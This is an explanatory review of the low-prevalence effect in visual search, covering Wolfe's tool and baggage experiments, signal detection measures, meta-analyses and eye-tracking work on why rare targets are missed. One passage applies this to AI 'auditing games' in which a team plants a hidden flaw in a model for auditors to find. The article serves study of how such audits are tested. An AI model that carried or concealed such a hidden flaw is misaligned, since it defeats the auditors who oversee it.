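# The low-prevalence effect: why searchers miss rare targets, and what this means for audits tested with planted flaws

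## What the low-prevalence effect is and how it was found

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. A target is whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in an X-ray image, and prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain one. The effect is a practical worry because many of the highest-stakes searches are for rare things, while most laboratory tests of searching use common ones.

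*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), published in *Nature*, reported the experiment that made the effect famous. Twelve observers looked for tools in pictures of semi-transparent objects that overlapped on a noisy background, somewhat like an X-ray of a packed bag. For each picture, they had to decide whether a tool was present. They earned points, which gave them some reason to try, and got feedback on their answers, which let them keep track of how often tools appeared.

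The experimenters varied the prevalence, the share of pictures that held a tool. Each observer did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10%, and 2,000 at 1%. Observers missed about 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10%, and 30% at 1%. They hardly ever reported a tool that was not there (0.03%). The lowest prevalence in the original experiment was 1%, though later accounts sometimes give it as 2%, perhaps because many follow-up experiments used that figure.

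The 30% miss rate in the 1% condition is based on only 20 tools per observer, the number in 2,000 trials, so one extra miss moves an observer's score by five percentage points. Across all twelve observers, the 1% condition had 240 tools, of which they missed roughly 72, and the 50% condition had 1,200, of which they missed roughly 84. If every tool is treated as an independent draw (a simplification, since some observers are better than others), the 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference from the 7% missed in the 50% condition.

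A more awkward feature of the design is that the 1% condition was ten times as long as the other two, so some of the extra misses might come from tiredness or boredom. Length cannot explain the whole effect, because the miss rate more than doubled from the 50% condition to the middle condition, which was equally long. But the experiment doesn't show how much the extra length added to the 30% miss rate in the 1% condition.

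### Four outcomes and what to count

A search of one case can end in four ways. If there is a target, the searcher either reports it (a hit) or says nothing is there (a miss). If there is no target, the searcher either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or says nothing is there (a correct rejection). The detection rate is the number of hits divided by the number of targets, and the miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without a target.

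The table applies the 2005 figures to 1,000 cases. In the middle column, which is hypothetical, targets are as rare as in the right-hand column, but the searcher is as good at finding them as when they were common. For simplicity, the false alarm rate is 0.03% throughout.

| Per 1,000 cases | 50% prevalence, 7% of targets missed | 1% prevalence, still 7% missed | 1% prevalence, 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
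| Cases with a target | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Hits | 465 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Misses | 35 | 0.7 | 3 |
| False alarms | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Correct rejections | about 500 | about 990 | about 990 |
| Detection rate | 93% | 93% | 70% |
| Share of all cases judged correctly | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The number of misses falls from 35 in the left-hand column to less than one in the middle column simply because there are fifty times fewer targets to miss. The searcher in the right-hand column has become much worse at finding targets, but still misses only 3, down from 35. A manager who counted missed weapons per thousand bags would think the screening had improved enormously.

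The finding is the difference between the middle and right-hand columns. With ten targets in the pile, a searcher who kept his old detection rate would miss 0.7 of them on average, but the real searcher misses 3. The detection rate is calculated only from cases that contain a target, so adding empty cases cannot change it unless the searcher does something different.

The bottom row shows why the share of cases judged correctly, which people often look at first, can be misleading. It rises as targets become rare, even while the searcher gets worse at finding them. At 1% prevalence, someone who marked every case as target-free without looking would be right 99% of the time.

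A verdict of "nothing found" is far more likely to be right when targets are rare, because there was probably nothing to find. In the left-hand column, about one clean verdict in 15 is wrong, because the searcher missed 35 targets among the roughly 535 cases passed. In the right-hand column, about one in 330 is wrong. But someone who applied the miss rate from the 50% test to rare targets would expect only about one wrong verdict in 1,400, which is too optimistic by a factor of more than four.

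### A word with two meanings

Medical writers use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate. In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that most psychologists use to analyse these experiments, it means d′, a measure of how well searchers can tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say yes. Both meanings are standard, and some papers on rare targets use both. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled results from 29 publications and found no reliable effect of prevalence on "sensitivity", meaning d′. A radiologist who took this to mean the detection rate would wrongly conclude that rarity does not make people miss more targets. In the 2005 experiment, the detection rate dropped from 93% to 70%.

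Both statements can be true because a searcher may start to demand more evidence before reporting a target, even while telling targets from non-targets as well as ever. From here on, "detection rate" means the share of targets found, and "discriminability" means d′.

### Why laboratories use 50%, and what the real figures are

The 2005 result troubled vision researchers because nearly everything they knew about search came from tasks in which targets were common. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes the standard task as one with a target on half the trials. In some tasks, every trial has a target, and participants report where it is or which way a line inside it tilts.

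Showing a target on half the trials lets researchers measure detection with fewer trials. An observer in a typical experiment performs several hundred searches. At 50% prevalence, 200 trials yield 100 targets and a fairly reliable estimate of the detection rate. At 1%, as in the experiment with the tools, 2,000 trials yield only 20 targets. At 0.3%, collecting 100 targets from one person would take about 33,000 trials, and someone who did only 300 would see one target on average. An even split also means that a person who guesses will be right half the time, whichever answer they prefer. The convention was reasonable for studying how attention moves over a display, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the resulting detection rate to predict performance in a hospital.

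Breast screening is the best-documented case. Wolfe's review reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, a prevalence of 0.3% to 0.4%. At that rate, a radiologist who read 50 exams a day would encounter a cancer about once every six working days. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, give about 0.5%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites 115 per 100,000 (0.115%) in Australia, but this is an incidence rate. Incidence normally counts new cases in a population over a year, so the figure is probably not comparable with a count of cancers among women who came for screening.

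Prevalence depends on what counts as the target, so a prevalence figure means little unless the target is specified. Mitroff and Biggs point out that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue that is one possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A radiologist may therefore be searching the same image for cancer in general, at 0.5% prevalence, and for a sign he has seldom seen, at a tenth of that prevalence. He also calls back many more women for further tests than turn out to have cancer, so if the target is "anything worth a second look", targets are not so rare.

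There is no equally good number for airport baggage. Caruso and colleagues put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review of research on screeners, says only that threats in X-rayed bags are very rare. A precise figure would be hard to get, because a count of the weapons that screeners find leaves out the unknown number they miss.

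These real prevalences are lower than those in most laboratory studies. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, most of the "low" conditions lay between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Experiments at lower prevalences are expensive because they need many more trials for each target. Most conclusions about mammography from laboratory studies are therefore extrapolated from prevalences of one in 20 or 50 to one in 300.

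### Where the question came from

Psychologists knew of a similar problem long before 2005. In the 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley studied vigilance, which involves watching or listening for an occasional odd signal among many ordinary ones, and found that people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were improbable. But those signals are brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so it was not obvious that the result would apply there too. Radiology researchers came to the question separately. In 1982 Harold Kundel published a paper on disease prevalence and radiological decisions, and his work suggested that rarity could bias radiologists' decisions and make their measured detection rates harder to interpret. Laboratory studies with radiologists followed, with mixed results. Becker and colleagues (2026),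 in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, credit radiology with raising the concern first and Wolfe's group with first studying it in visual cognition. The study with the tools used pictures that stayed in view and still found a large effect. It also led to a large body of research, and Caruso and colleagues screened 782 articles that cite it.

Researchers have repeated the basic result many times, using pictures of luggage, medical images and displays as simple as a letter T among letter Ls. Caruso and colleagues summarise the effect as usually raising the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40% when prevalence falls and nothing else changes. This may happen because searchers require more evidence before they report a target, because they stop looking sooner, or both.

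### The question for anyone who tests a searcher

A person's detection rate can change with how common the targets are. The twelve observers of 2005 found 93% of the tools at 50% prevalence but only 70% at 1%, although the tools and the kind of picture were the same. Someone who had tested them only at 50% prevalence and then put them to work at 1% would have greatly overestimated the share of tools they would find, even though the test result was accurate.

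This matters because testers can seldom avoid the problem. To measure a detection rate, they have to know where the targets are, but ordinary work contains few targets, and those are not labelled. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks may be found years later or never. So testers plant targets, for example by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans or adding known cancers to a set of mammograms. Unless they plant very few, targets become more common than in ordinary work, and often the searcher knows that he is taking a test.

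Audits of AI models have recently been tested in the same way. In an "auditing game", one team builds a hidden flaw into a model and a second team tries to find it. The second team usually knows that there is a flaw, so for them the prevalence is 100%. An auditor who examines a model before its release does not know whether there is a flaw to find, and the kind he is looking for may be rare. He will not necessarily do worse than the players of the game, because the low-prevalence effect was found in a different kind of search and may not appear in audits. The observers in the laboratory gave thousands of quick answers to pictures, whereas an audit can take days and involves a good deal of reasoning.

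Radiologists, baggage screeners and auditors all need to know when a detection rate measured where targets are common, or known to be present, also holds where targets are rare.

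## How rarity raises the evidence a searcher demands

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint pale patch on a mammogram. It could be a tumour or ordinary tissue. Whether she reports it depends on how suspicious it looks and how strong the evidence must be before she reports a patch. If hardly any of the women she screens have cancer, nearly all such patches are harmless, so she has good reason to demand stronger evidence and let this one pass. But some tumours look like this too, and she will miss more of them even though she saw them.

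Signal detection theory makes this idea precise enough to calculate how many rare targets a perfectly rational searcher would miss, and the number is surprisingly large.

### Two overlapping bell curves

The theory assumes that a single number can represent how much evidence for a target a searcher gets from examining a case. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain how this applies to airport screeners. Bags with a weapon produce more evidence on average than bags without one, but the amount varies from bag to bag. A hairdryer can look like a gun, and a gun seen end-on can be hard to recognise. A graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs has two bell curves, one for harmless bags and another, further to the right, for bags with a weapon. Where the curves overlap, a screener cannot be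 sure which kind of bag she is looking at.

She has to draw a line, called her criterion, and report every bag whose evidence exceeds it. The part of the weapon curve to the right of the line is her detection rate, and the part of the harmless curve to the right is her false alarm rate. If she moves the line to the right, she raises fewer false alarms but also finds fewer weapons. As long as the curves overlap, no position of the line eliminates both kinds of error.

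Two numbers describe this picture. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means that the searcher is strict (the literature says "conservative"). Researchers can calculate both from the detection rate, which the formulas call the hit rate, and the false alarm rate:

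d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A searcher who finds 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the other cases has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second searcher, who finds 50% of targets and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the other cases, also has a d′ of 2 but a c of 1. The second searcher misses about three times as many targets but is equally good at telling targets from non-targets.

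### What an ideal searcher would do

Suppose a searcher wants to keep the total harm from her mistakes as low as possible. To decide how much evidence to require before reporting a target, she needs to know the prevalence, p, how much worse a miss is than a hit, and how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. She should report a target whenever staying silent would do more harm on average than reporting one.

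This gives a minimum for the strength of the evidence, usually written β. She should report a target only if the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a case without one. The rarer the targets, the higher β has to be, because the evidence must outweigh the long odds against a target. The more a miss costs, the lower β should be. In logarithms, the two influences simply add up:

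ln β = ln[(1 − p) / p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

c = ln β / d′

The second line converts this into a position on the graph. The conversion works because, when the two curves are equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by d′ for every standard deviation to the right of the midpoint.

The table applies the rule to a searcher with a d′ of 2.5.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Ideal c | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases |
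|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 0 | 89% | 11% | 53 | 53 |
| 10% | same as a false alarm | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% | 36 | 15 |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 89% | 11% | 1 | 105 |

In the first three rows, the two kinds of mistake count equally, and the ideal detection rate falls from 89% to 28%. It falls because the searcher needs a stricter criterion to make as few mistakes as possible, even though she is as alert, careful and able to see targets as before. If she kept the neutral criterion at 1% prevalence, she would make about 106 mistakes per 1,000 cases, nearly all of them false alarms. With the strict criterion she makes about eight, only slightly fewer than the ten she would make by never reporting a target.

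In the last row, a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. This exactly cancels the odds of 99 to 1 against a target, so the ideal criterion returns to zero and the detection rate to 89%. The searcher then raises about 105 false alarms for every nine targets found. In this case, a searcher who kept the strict criterion would do more than three times as much harm as one who used the neutral criterion.

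So whether it is right to miss most of the rare targets depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A student in a laboratory who earns a point for every correct answer does well to say "nothing there" when in doubt. At an airport, a false alarm leads to a second check of the bag, typically a hand search and a test for traces of explosives, while a missed bomb could bring down an aircraft, so a miss is probably far more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Radiologists who call back many more women than turn out to have cancer already act as if a miss were much worse than a false alarm.

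Some evidence suggests that people respond to penalties for errors in the direction the rule requires. Navalpakkam and colleagues found in 2009 that observers facing a heavy penalty for misses reported rare targets more readily and performed at the ideal level.

Because the formula divides by d′, rarity reduces detection most when targets are hard to tell from non-targets. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 4, the ideal searcher's detection rate falls from 98% at 50% prevalence to 80% at 1%. With a d′ of 1.5, it falls from 77% to about 1%. A test that uses only obvious targets could therefore understate the effect of rarity on subtle ones.

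The rule also assumes that the searcher knows p. Real searchers have to go by perceived prevalence, which may be wrong.

### The baggage experiments of 2007

The tool-search experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005 could not show whether observers had moved their criterion, because they made too few false alarms. Their false alarm rate of 0.03% comes to about eight false alarms in some 27,000 pictures without a tool, and at that rate one would expect fewer than one in the whole 50% condition. We therefore can't tell whether false alarms became rarer as the tools did, and without a usable false alarm rate, d′ and c mean little.

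Wolfe's group therefore ran new experiments with a harder task, published in 2007 as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Observers looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage, in which harmless objects were easier to mistake for weapons. When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, observers missed a considerably larger share of the weapons, as expected. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their d′ barely changed.

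The fall in false alarms is important because if observers had only become worse at recognising weapons, for example through boredom, they would have had no particular reason to make fewer mistakes about harmless bags. A stricter criterion explains both the extra misses and the fall in false alarms. Signal detection theory also predicts this shift, since changing how often the signal appears is a textbook way to move people's criterion.

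Searchers demand less evidence when targets are very common. When Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) raised prevalence as high as 98% in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, observers missed very few targets but made markedly more false alarms.

### Why d′ can move when discriminability has not

In the 2007 baggage experiments, d′ was, oddly, slightly higher when weapons were rare. Taken literally, this would mean that rarity made people better at telling weapons from harmless objects.

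The likelier explanation is that the two bell curves differ in width, although the formula for d′ assumes they are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues point out that some weapons are easier to see than others, and this extra variety may widen the curve for bags with a weapon. Researchers can check by having the same searchers use several criteria and plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate). If the curves are equally wide, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. The averages from the 2007 experiments seem to lie on a line with a slope of 0.6, and Wolfe and Van Wert's later data gave 0.56. A slope of 0.6 means that the curve for harmless bags is 60% as wide as the curve for bags with a weapon.

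An invented example shows how much this matters. Take a searcher whose results always lie on one such line with a slope of 0.6. With a lax criterion he finds 84% of the weapons and raises false alarms on 20% of the harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 1.84. With a strict criterion he finds 61% and raises false alarms on 2%, which gives a d′ of 2.32. He seems to have improved, but only his criterion has moved. A different measure, d_a, allows for unequal widths:

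d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the slope. With s at 0.6, d_a is 1.82 for both criteria, as it should be.

Experiments that vary prevalence can't confirm this explanation on their own. A slope of 0.6 could come from curves of unequal width, but it could also arise if the curves were equally wide and people discriminated better when targets were rare. Separating the two requires changing the criterion without changing the prevalence. Sterchi and colleagues did this with 31 professional airport screeners, who judged 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners decided once as they normally would and once under instructions to report more readily. Under those instructions, d′ fell, while d_a with a slope of 0.6 stayed the same. This held for both weapons they knew from training and unfamiliar ones. Their eye movements suggested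 that the instructions had changed how they decided rather than how they searched.

In a second experiment, 124 security officers rated their confidence in each judgement. Researchers can use such ratings to estimate the slope without asking officers to change their behaviour, and here the estimate was 0.5. Sterchi and colleagues recommend that anyone without such data calculate d_a with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′.

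This makes unequal curves a convincing explanation for the apparent improvement in 2007. It also creates a problem for studies that report no change in d′. If the searcher in the invented example had found only 41% of the weapons with the strict criterion, instead of 61%, his d′ would have stayed at 1.84, but his d_a would have dropped from 1.82 to 1.23. So when targets vary a lot in difficulty, d′ can stay the same even though discriminability has fallen.

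### How people compare with the ideal

By a rough comparison, people don't seem to become as strict as the ideal searcher with equal costs. In the usual pattern described by Caruso and colleagues, people's misses rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% as targets become rare. The ideal searcher in the table starts at a similar rate, missing 11% of targets at 50% prevalence, but would miss 47% at 5% prevalence and 62% at 2%, the range typical of low-prevalence conditions in these experiments.

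Observers in the laboratory behave as if misses were worse than false alarms. A searcher with a d′ of 2.5 who missed 35% of targets at 5% prevalence would be acting as if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alarm. The same miss rate at 2% prevalence would mean treating a miss as nearly six times as bad. These figures assume equally wide curves and rely on averages from very different tasks, so they give only an order of magnitude. But they suggest that these observers, if anything, report rare targets more readily than they should if their only aim is to be right as often as possible. They would still be much too reluctant to report targets in a job where a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

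Schwark and colleagues proposed in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) that observers may simply try to make about as many misses as false alarms, without weighing how serious each error is. At 50% prevalence, this leads to a neutral criterion. When targets are rare, there are few chances to miss one and many to raise a false alarm, so keeping the two counts equal requires a strict criterion.

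A searcher with this habit and a d′ of 2.5 would miss about 34% of targets at 5% prevalence and 45% at 2%. These rates are closer to what people do than those of an ideal searcher who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At 1% prevalence, the habit would lead to roughly five misses and five false alarms per 1,000 cases. The searcher would miss about half the targets and make about as many errors as if she had reported nothing.

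Schwark and colleagues tested the idea by giving participants false feedback that exaggerated their misses. The participants raised more false alarms and found more targets, as the proposal predicts. But the feedback also implied that there were more targets to miss. If participants concluded that targets were fairly common, the ordinary rule for an ideal searcher would also make them less strict. The result fits both explanations, and the paper's abstract stresses the importance of perceived prevalence.

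### The pooled evidence

The best summary of how far the criterion moves is a meta-analysis that Caruso and colleagues published in July 2026. They compared conditions with 1% to 30% prevalence to conditions with 40% to 60% prevalence, using only peer-reviewed studies in English from which they could calculate both d′ and c. Their searches found 1,948 articles, including duplicates, and yielded 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The meta-analysis includes the 2007 baggage experiments but not the 2005 tool experiment.

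They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the value at low prevalence from the value at medium prevalence, so a negative g for the criterion means observers were stricter when targets were rare.

| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval for a new study |
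|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The average criterion shift is more than twice the g of 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. Based on the prediction interval, a new study should nearly always find that people become stricter, but the shift might be anything from barely noticeable to extremely large.

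On average, d′ did not change reliably, although single studies may find a change. Caruso and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the criterion. The evidence for a criterion shift is strong, but the evidence that discriminability stays the same is weaker because they measured it with d′. In tasks where the curve for targets is wider than the curve for non-targets, a stricter criterion alone should make d′ rise. Discriminability could therefore fall somewhat even though average d′ stays flat, at least in tasks that resemble baggage screening.

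Caruso and colleagues then looked for study features that might explain why results differed. They ran 24 tests, half on the criterion and half on d′, and two were significant, both for the criterion. The criterion shifted more in studies that told observers after every trial whether they had been right (b = −0.97, with a confidence interval from −1.86 to −0.08), probably because this feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. It also shifted more when the difference in prevalence between the two conditions was larger.

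About one of the 24 tests would have come out significant by chance even if none of the features mattered, so either result could be a false positive. The feedback result is more credible than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the researchers had predicted it and separate experiments support it. If it is right, laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the criterion shift for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Summaries given only after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

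Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference to the shift in criterion. Radiologists and security officers appeared to shift theirs about as much as novices did, but the studies vary so much that a modest difference could easily go unnoticed.

Missing data is a more serious weakness. Around 140 comparisons met the conditions for inclusion, but Caruso and colleagues had to leave out more than half because the publications did not report enough and the data were not otherwise available. If studies with striking results tended to report them more fully, the average would be too high.

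There are other signs that the average may be too high. Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts than bigger ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the tasks are a likelier reason. They may be right, but their data can't rule out publication bias, and they had excluded unpublished work from the start. However, when they did not know how closely the same person's scores in two conditions were related, they treated the scores as coming from different people, which they say makes the estimate too low. The true average could be well below 1.80, though even half that would be a large effect.

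The only earlier meta-analysis, in Todd Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), covered 37 comparisons from 13 publications and reached the same main conclusion, that rarity changes the criterion and not d′. The two analyses are not fully independent because they share seven publications, but 22 of the 29 publications in the newer analysis were not in Horowitz's. Horowitz did not examine feedback. Like Caruso and colleagues, he found no reliable influence of expertise.

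The two analyses disagree about whether the type of picture affects the size of the criterion shift. Horowitz found smaller shifts with simulated baggage and larger ones with simple shapes, while Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference. Caruso and colleagues had too little data on shapes to draw a useful conclusion, so the conflict is about baggage. Their newer result on baggage deserves more trust because it rests on more studies and accounts for the tendency of comparisons from the same publication to resemble each other. Horowitz described no such adjustment.

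Neither analysis establishes how strict people become at the prevalences found in real screening. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in the criterion grows roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 per percentage point. Going from 2% to 0.3%, about the prevalence of cancer in breast screening, widens the gap by only 1.7 points and would add less than 0.1 to the shift. For an ideal searcher, however, the criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, and the same step would raise it by about 50%. Few experiments have tested such low prevalences and their results vary widely, so the data give little basis for deciding whether the criterion would barely change or become much stricter.

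## Other ways in which rare targets are missed

A strict criterion can explain why a radiologist notices a tumour but doesn't report it, but not why she misses one in a part of the mammogram she never looked at. Signal detection theory treats each image as a single piece of evidence, but searching an image takes many small decisions about where to look, whether the thing in view is a target and whether to continue. Rarity could affect all of these decisions. It could also make her press the wrong button or make her mind wander.

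### Two thresholds in one search

The usual account of these decisions is a model that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, building on earlier work by Chun and Wolfe. Suppose someone has to say whether there is a T among 24 shapes, where the rest are misshapen Ls.

1. She takes in the whole display at a glance. Some shapes stand out because they are conspicuous or look a little like a T, and she turns to those first.
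2. She inspects one shape and gathers evidence about it. Her criterion determines how much evidence she needs before she calls it a T. If she accepts it, she answers "present" and the search is over.
3. If she rejects it, she moves on to the next shape.
4. Meanwhile, a signal to give up has been building in the background. When it reaches her quitting threshold, she answers "absent", even if she has not inspected every shape.

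In this model, rarity makes the criterion stricter and also lowers the quitting threshold. A searcher can therefore miss a target by rejecting it or by giving up before she gets to it. Leaving lucky guesses aside, her detection rate is the product of two shares:

detection rate = share of targets inspected × share of inspected targets accepted

In a hypothetical example, a searcher who inspects 80% of the targets and judges 90% of those to be targets finds 72% of all targets. If rarity lowers these shares to 60% and 75%, she finds only 45%.

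Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment with 98% prevalence tested a simpler explanation, that when targets are rare, people answer "absent" so often that they may start to do it quickly and automatically, and make careless mistakes. If so, people who see a target on nearly every trial should do the same with "present". They did raise more false alarms, but their "present" answers were no faster than usual, and they became much slower to give the rare "absent" answers.

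In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly between 0% and 100% over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. If rarity only moved a single overall criterion, "present" answers would normally speed up as "absent" answers slowed down. The steady "present" times are a good reason to treat quitting as a separate threshold.

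Besides prevalence, the time that targets take to find also affects the quitting threshold. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked people's eye movements and used them to add a target to the display unnoticed after the search had begun. When the target arrived after two seconds instead of four, people also gave up sooner on displays without a target, after inspecting fewer items. In one experiment, they answered "absent" more than three seconds sooner, or 25% faster, than people who searched ordinary displays. It seems that people learn how long a target usually takes to find and stop searching accordingly. Searchers who have recently met only easy targets would presumably give up too soon on hard ones, though this experiment did not test that.

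### Where the eyes went

An eye tracker can show whether a searcher looked at the target she missed. Peltier and Becker (2016) distinguish selection errors, in which the searcher never inspects the target, from identification errors, in which she inspects it without recognising it. Selection errors made up 76% of the misses in their experiment at 10% prevalence, according to *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024).

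That figure is a share of all the misses at 10% prevalence, so it does not mean that giving up early causes 76% of the low-prevalence effect. Some of those misses would have happened at 50% prevalence too, since people also give up too early when targets are common. Finding out how much early quitting contributes to the effect would require comparing the number of selection errors at the two prevalences.

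In the same experiment, people seemed to apply a stricter criterion for calling a shape a target. When targets were rare, they looked at harmless shapes more briefly and at targets for longer before deciding. Peltier and Becker interpreted this to mean that people start closer to rejecting each shape, so they need little evidence to reject a harmless one and a lot to accept a real target.

Two other eye-tracking studies, by Hout and colleagues (2015) and Godwin and colleagues (2015), also found both kinds of error. People often failed to look at rare targets, and when they did look, they were more likely to reject a rare target than a common one. They also took longer both to reach rare targets and to recognise them. Hout and colleagues found that rarity still increased misses when items appeared one after another in rapid succession. A lower quitting threshold does not explain those misses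 well, because the searcher cannot end such a sequence early.

Peltier and Becker later tracked the eyes of 39 students who looked for a T among 24 shapes at three prevalences (*Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, 2017). On a third of the trials, the students searched for as long as they liked. On the others, the display vanished after five or ten fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot), and the students had to answer from what they had seen.

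| Prevalence | Shapes inspected, out of 24 | Time to answer "absent" correctly | Targets found | False alarms when the display vanished after five fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 5.4 s | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 9.6 | 7.0 s | 67% | 34% |
| 90% | 12.9 | 8.7 s | 82% | 68% |

The middle three columns come from the trials without a limit. As targets became rarer, the students inspected fewer shapes, gave up sooner and found fewer targets, as the model predicts.

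At 10% prevalence, searchers inspected only about 30% of the shapes but found 44% of the targets, more than they would have found by inspecting the same number of shapes at random. They may have gone to the likeliest shapes first, or noticed some of the Ts without looking directly at them.

The last column is a problem for the model, which assumes that people answer "absent" whenever they stop without finding a target. With little evidence either way, the students often guessed "present", and they did so more often when targets were more common. *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) had already reported this kind of guessing. Participants looking for an X among other letters could earn bonus points by clicking on it, or could press a button to say only that it was there. Anyone who had found the X had good reason to click on it, yet people often pressed the button, especially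 when the X appeared on 96% of trials rather than 50%. In another experiment, people showed a similar pattern even though no X ever appeared.

Guessing makes people look better at finding common targets than they are, because some of the guesses are right. But guessing explains little of the low-prevalence effect in Peltier and Becker's experiment. If every false alarm in the trials without a limit was a guess, and people guessed as often when they had overlooked a target, correct guesses would account for about five percentage points of the detection rate at 90% prevalence, two at 50% and almost none at 10%. Without those guesses, the detection rate would still fall from about 77% at 90% prevalence to 44% at 10%.

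Radiologists may make these errors in different proportions. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography lie in areas that the radiologist did not search. If that is right, radiologists miss most of these cancers in places they did look at. The students in the 2016 study mostly missed targets they had not inspected. Unlike a T, a faint tumour is often hard to recognise even when one looks at it, so the laboratory figure of 76% probably reflects the use of simple shapes more than how people search in general.

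### Searches with no end to reach

In some searches, such as sonar monitoring, the operator watches a changing screen and responds only when a target appears, without ever having to answer "absent". If the low-prevalence effect came mainly from giving up early, it should shrink in these tasks, because there is no single display to give up on.

Becker and colleagues tested this with 24 shapes that drifted across a screen for 24 minutes. Each shape took about six seconds to cross, and a new one appeared whenever an old one left. Participants pressed a key when they saw a target. A target appeared in 10% of six-second stretches for one group and 40% for another, but participants could not tell the stretches apart. Two other groups searched ordinary still displays, each lasting six seconds, at the same two prevalences.

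Across still and moving displays, the 193 participants found 48% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%. Becker and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between the two kinds of display. Judging by their averages, rarity lowered detection by about four percentage points when the shapes stood still and about six when they moved.

In a second experiment, a common target appeared in 40% of the displays or stretches and a rare one in 10%. Because half of them held a target, people had no obvious reason to quit early, even when the displays were still. Even so, they found a smaller share of the rare targets (37%) than of the common ones (41%), again with no reliable difference between still and moving displays.

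Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity affects the first glance of a search, when some shapes stand out. The searcher inspects a shape only if it stands out enough to pass what they call the activation threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, fewer shapes attract a closer look. In a still display, the searcher then runs out of candidates sooner and answers "absent", so a higher threshold would also explain why people quit early. In a moving display, she keeps watching but lets more shapes drift past uninspected. Participants found most of the moving targets near the upper middle of the screen, so they may have kept their eyes there and waited for shapes to arrive.

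This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments did not measure the activation threshold. They ran online without eye tracking, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have looked away or stopped searching at times, which would be a kind of quitting. It is also uncertain whether the effect was equally large in both kinds of display. In the first experiment, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects was more than eight percentage points either way, larger than either effect.

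A stricter criterion might also be enough to explain the misses in moving displays. Becker and colleagues doubt this because most of the misses in the 2016 eye-tracking study were targets that people never inspected. But the displays in that study stood still, so people could give up early, and the proportion of missed targets that were never inspected may be quite different when they can't.

The false-alarm results weakly support the activation threshold. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but they did not fall reliably when targets were rare. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used shapes that stayed in place and gradually changed colour, and also found that rarity increased misses without affecting false alarms. With moving shapes, however, false alarms were so rare (1.6%) that a further fall would be hard to detect.

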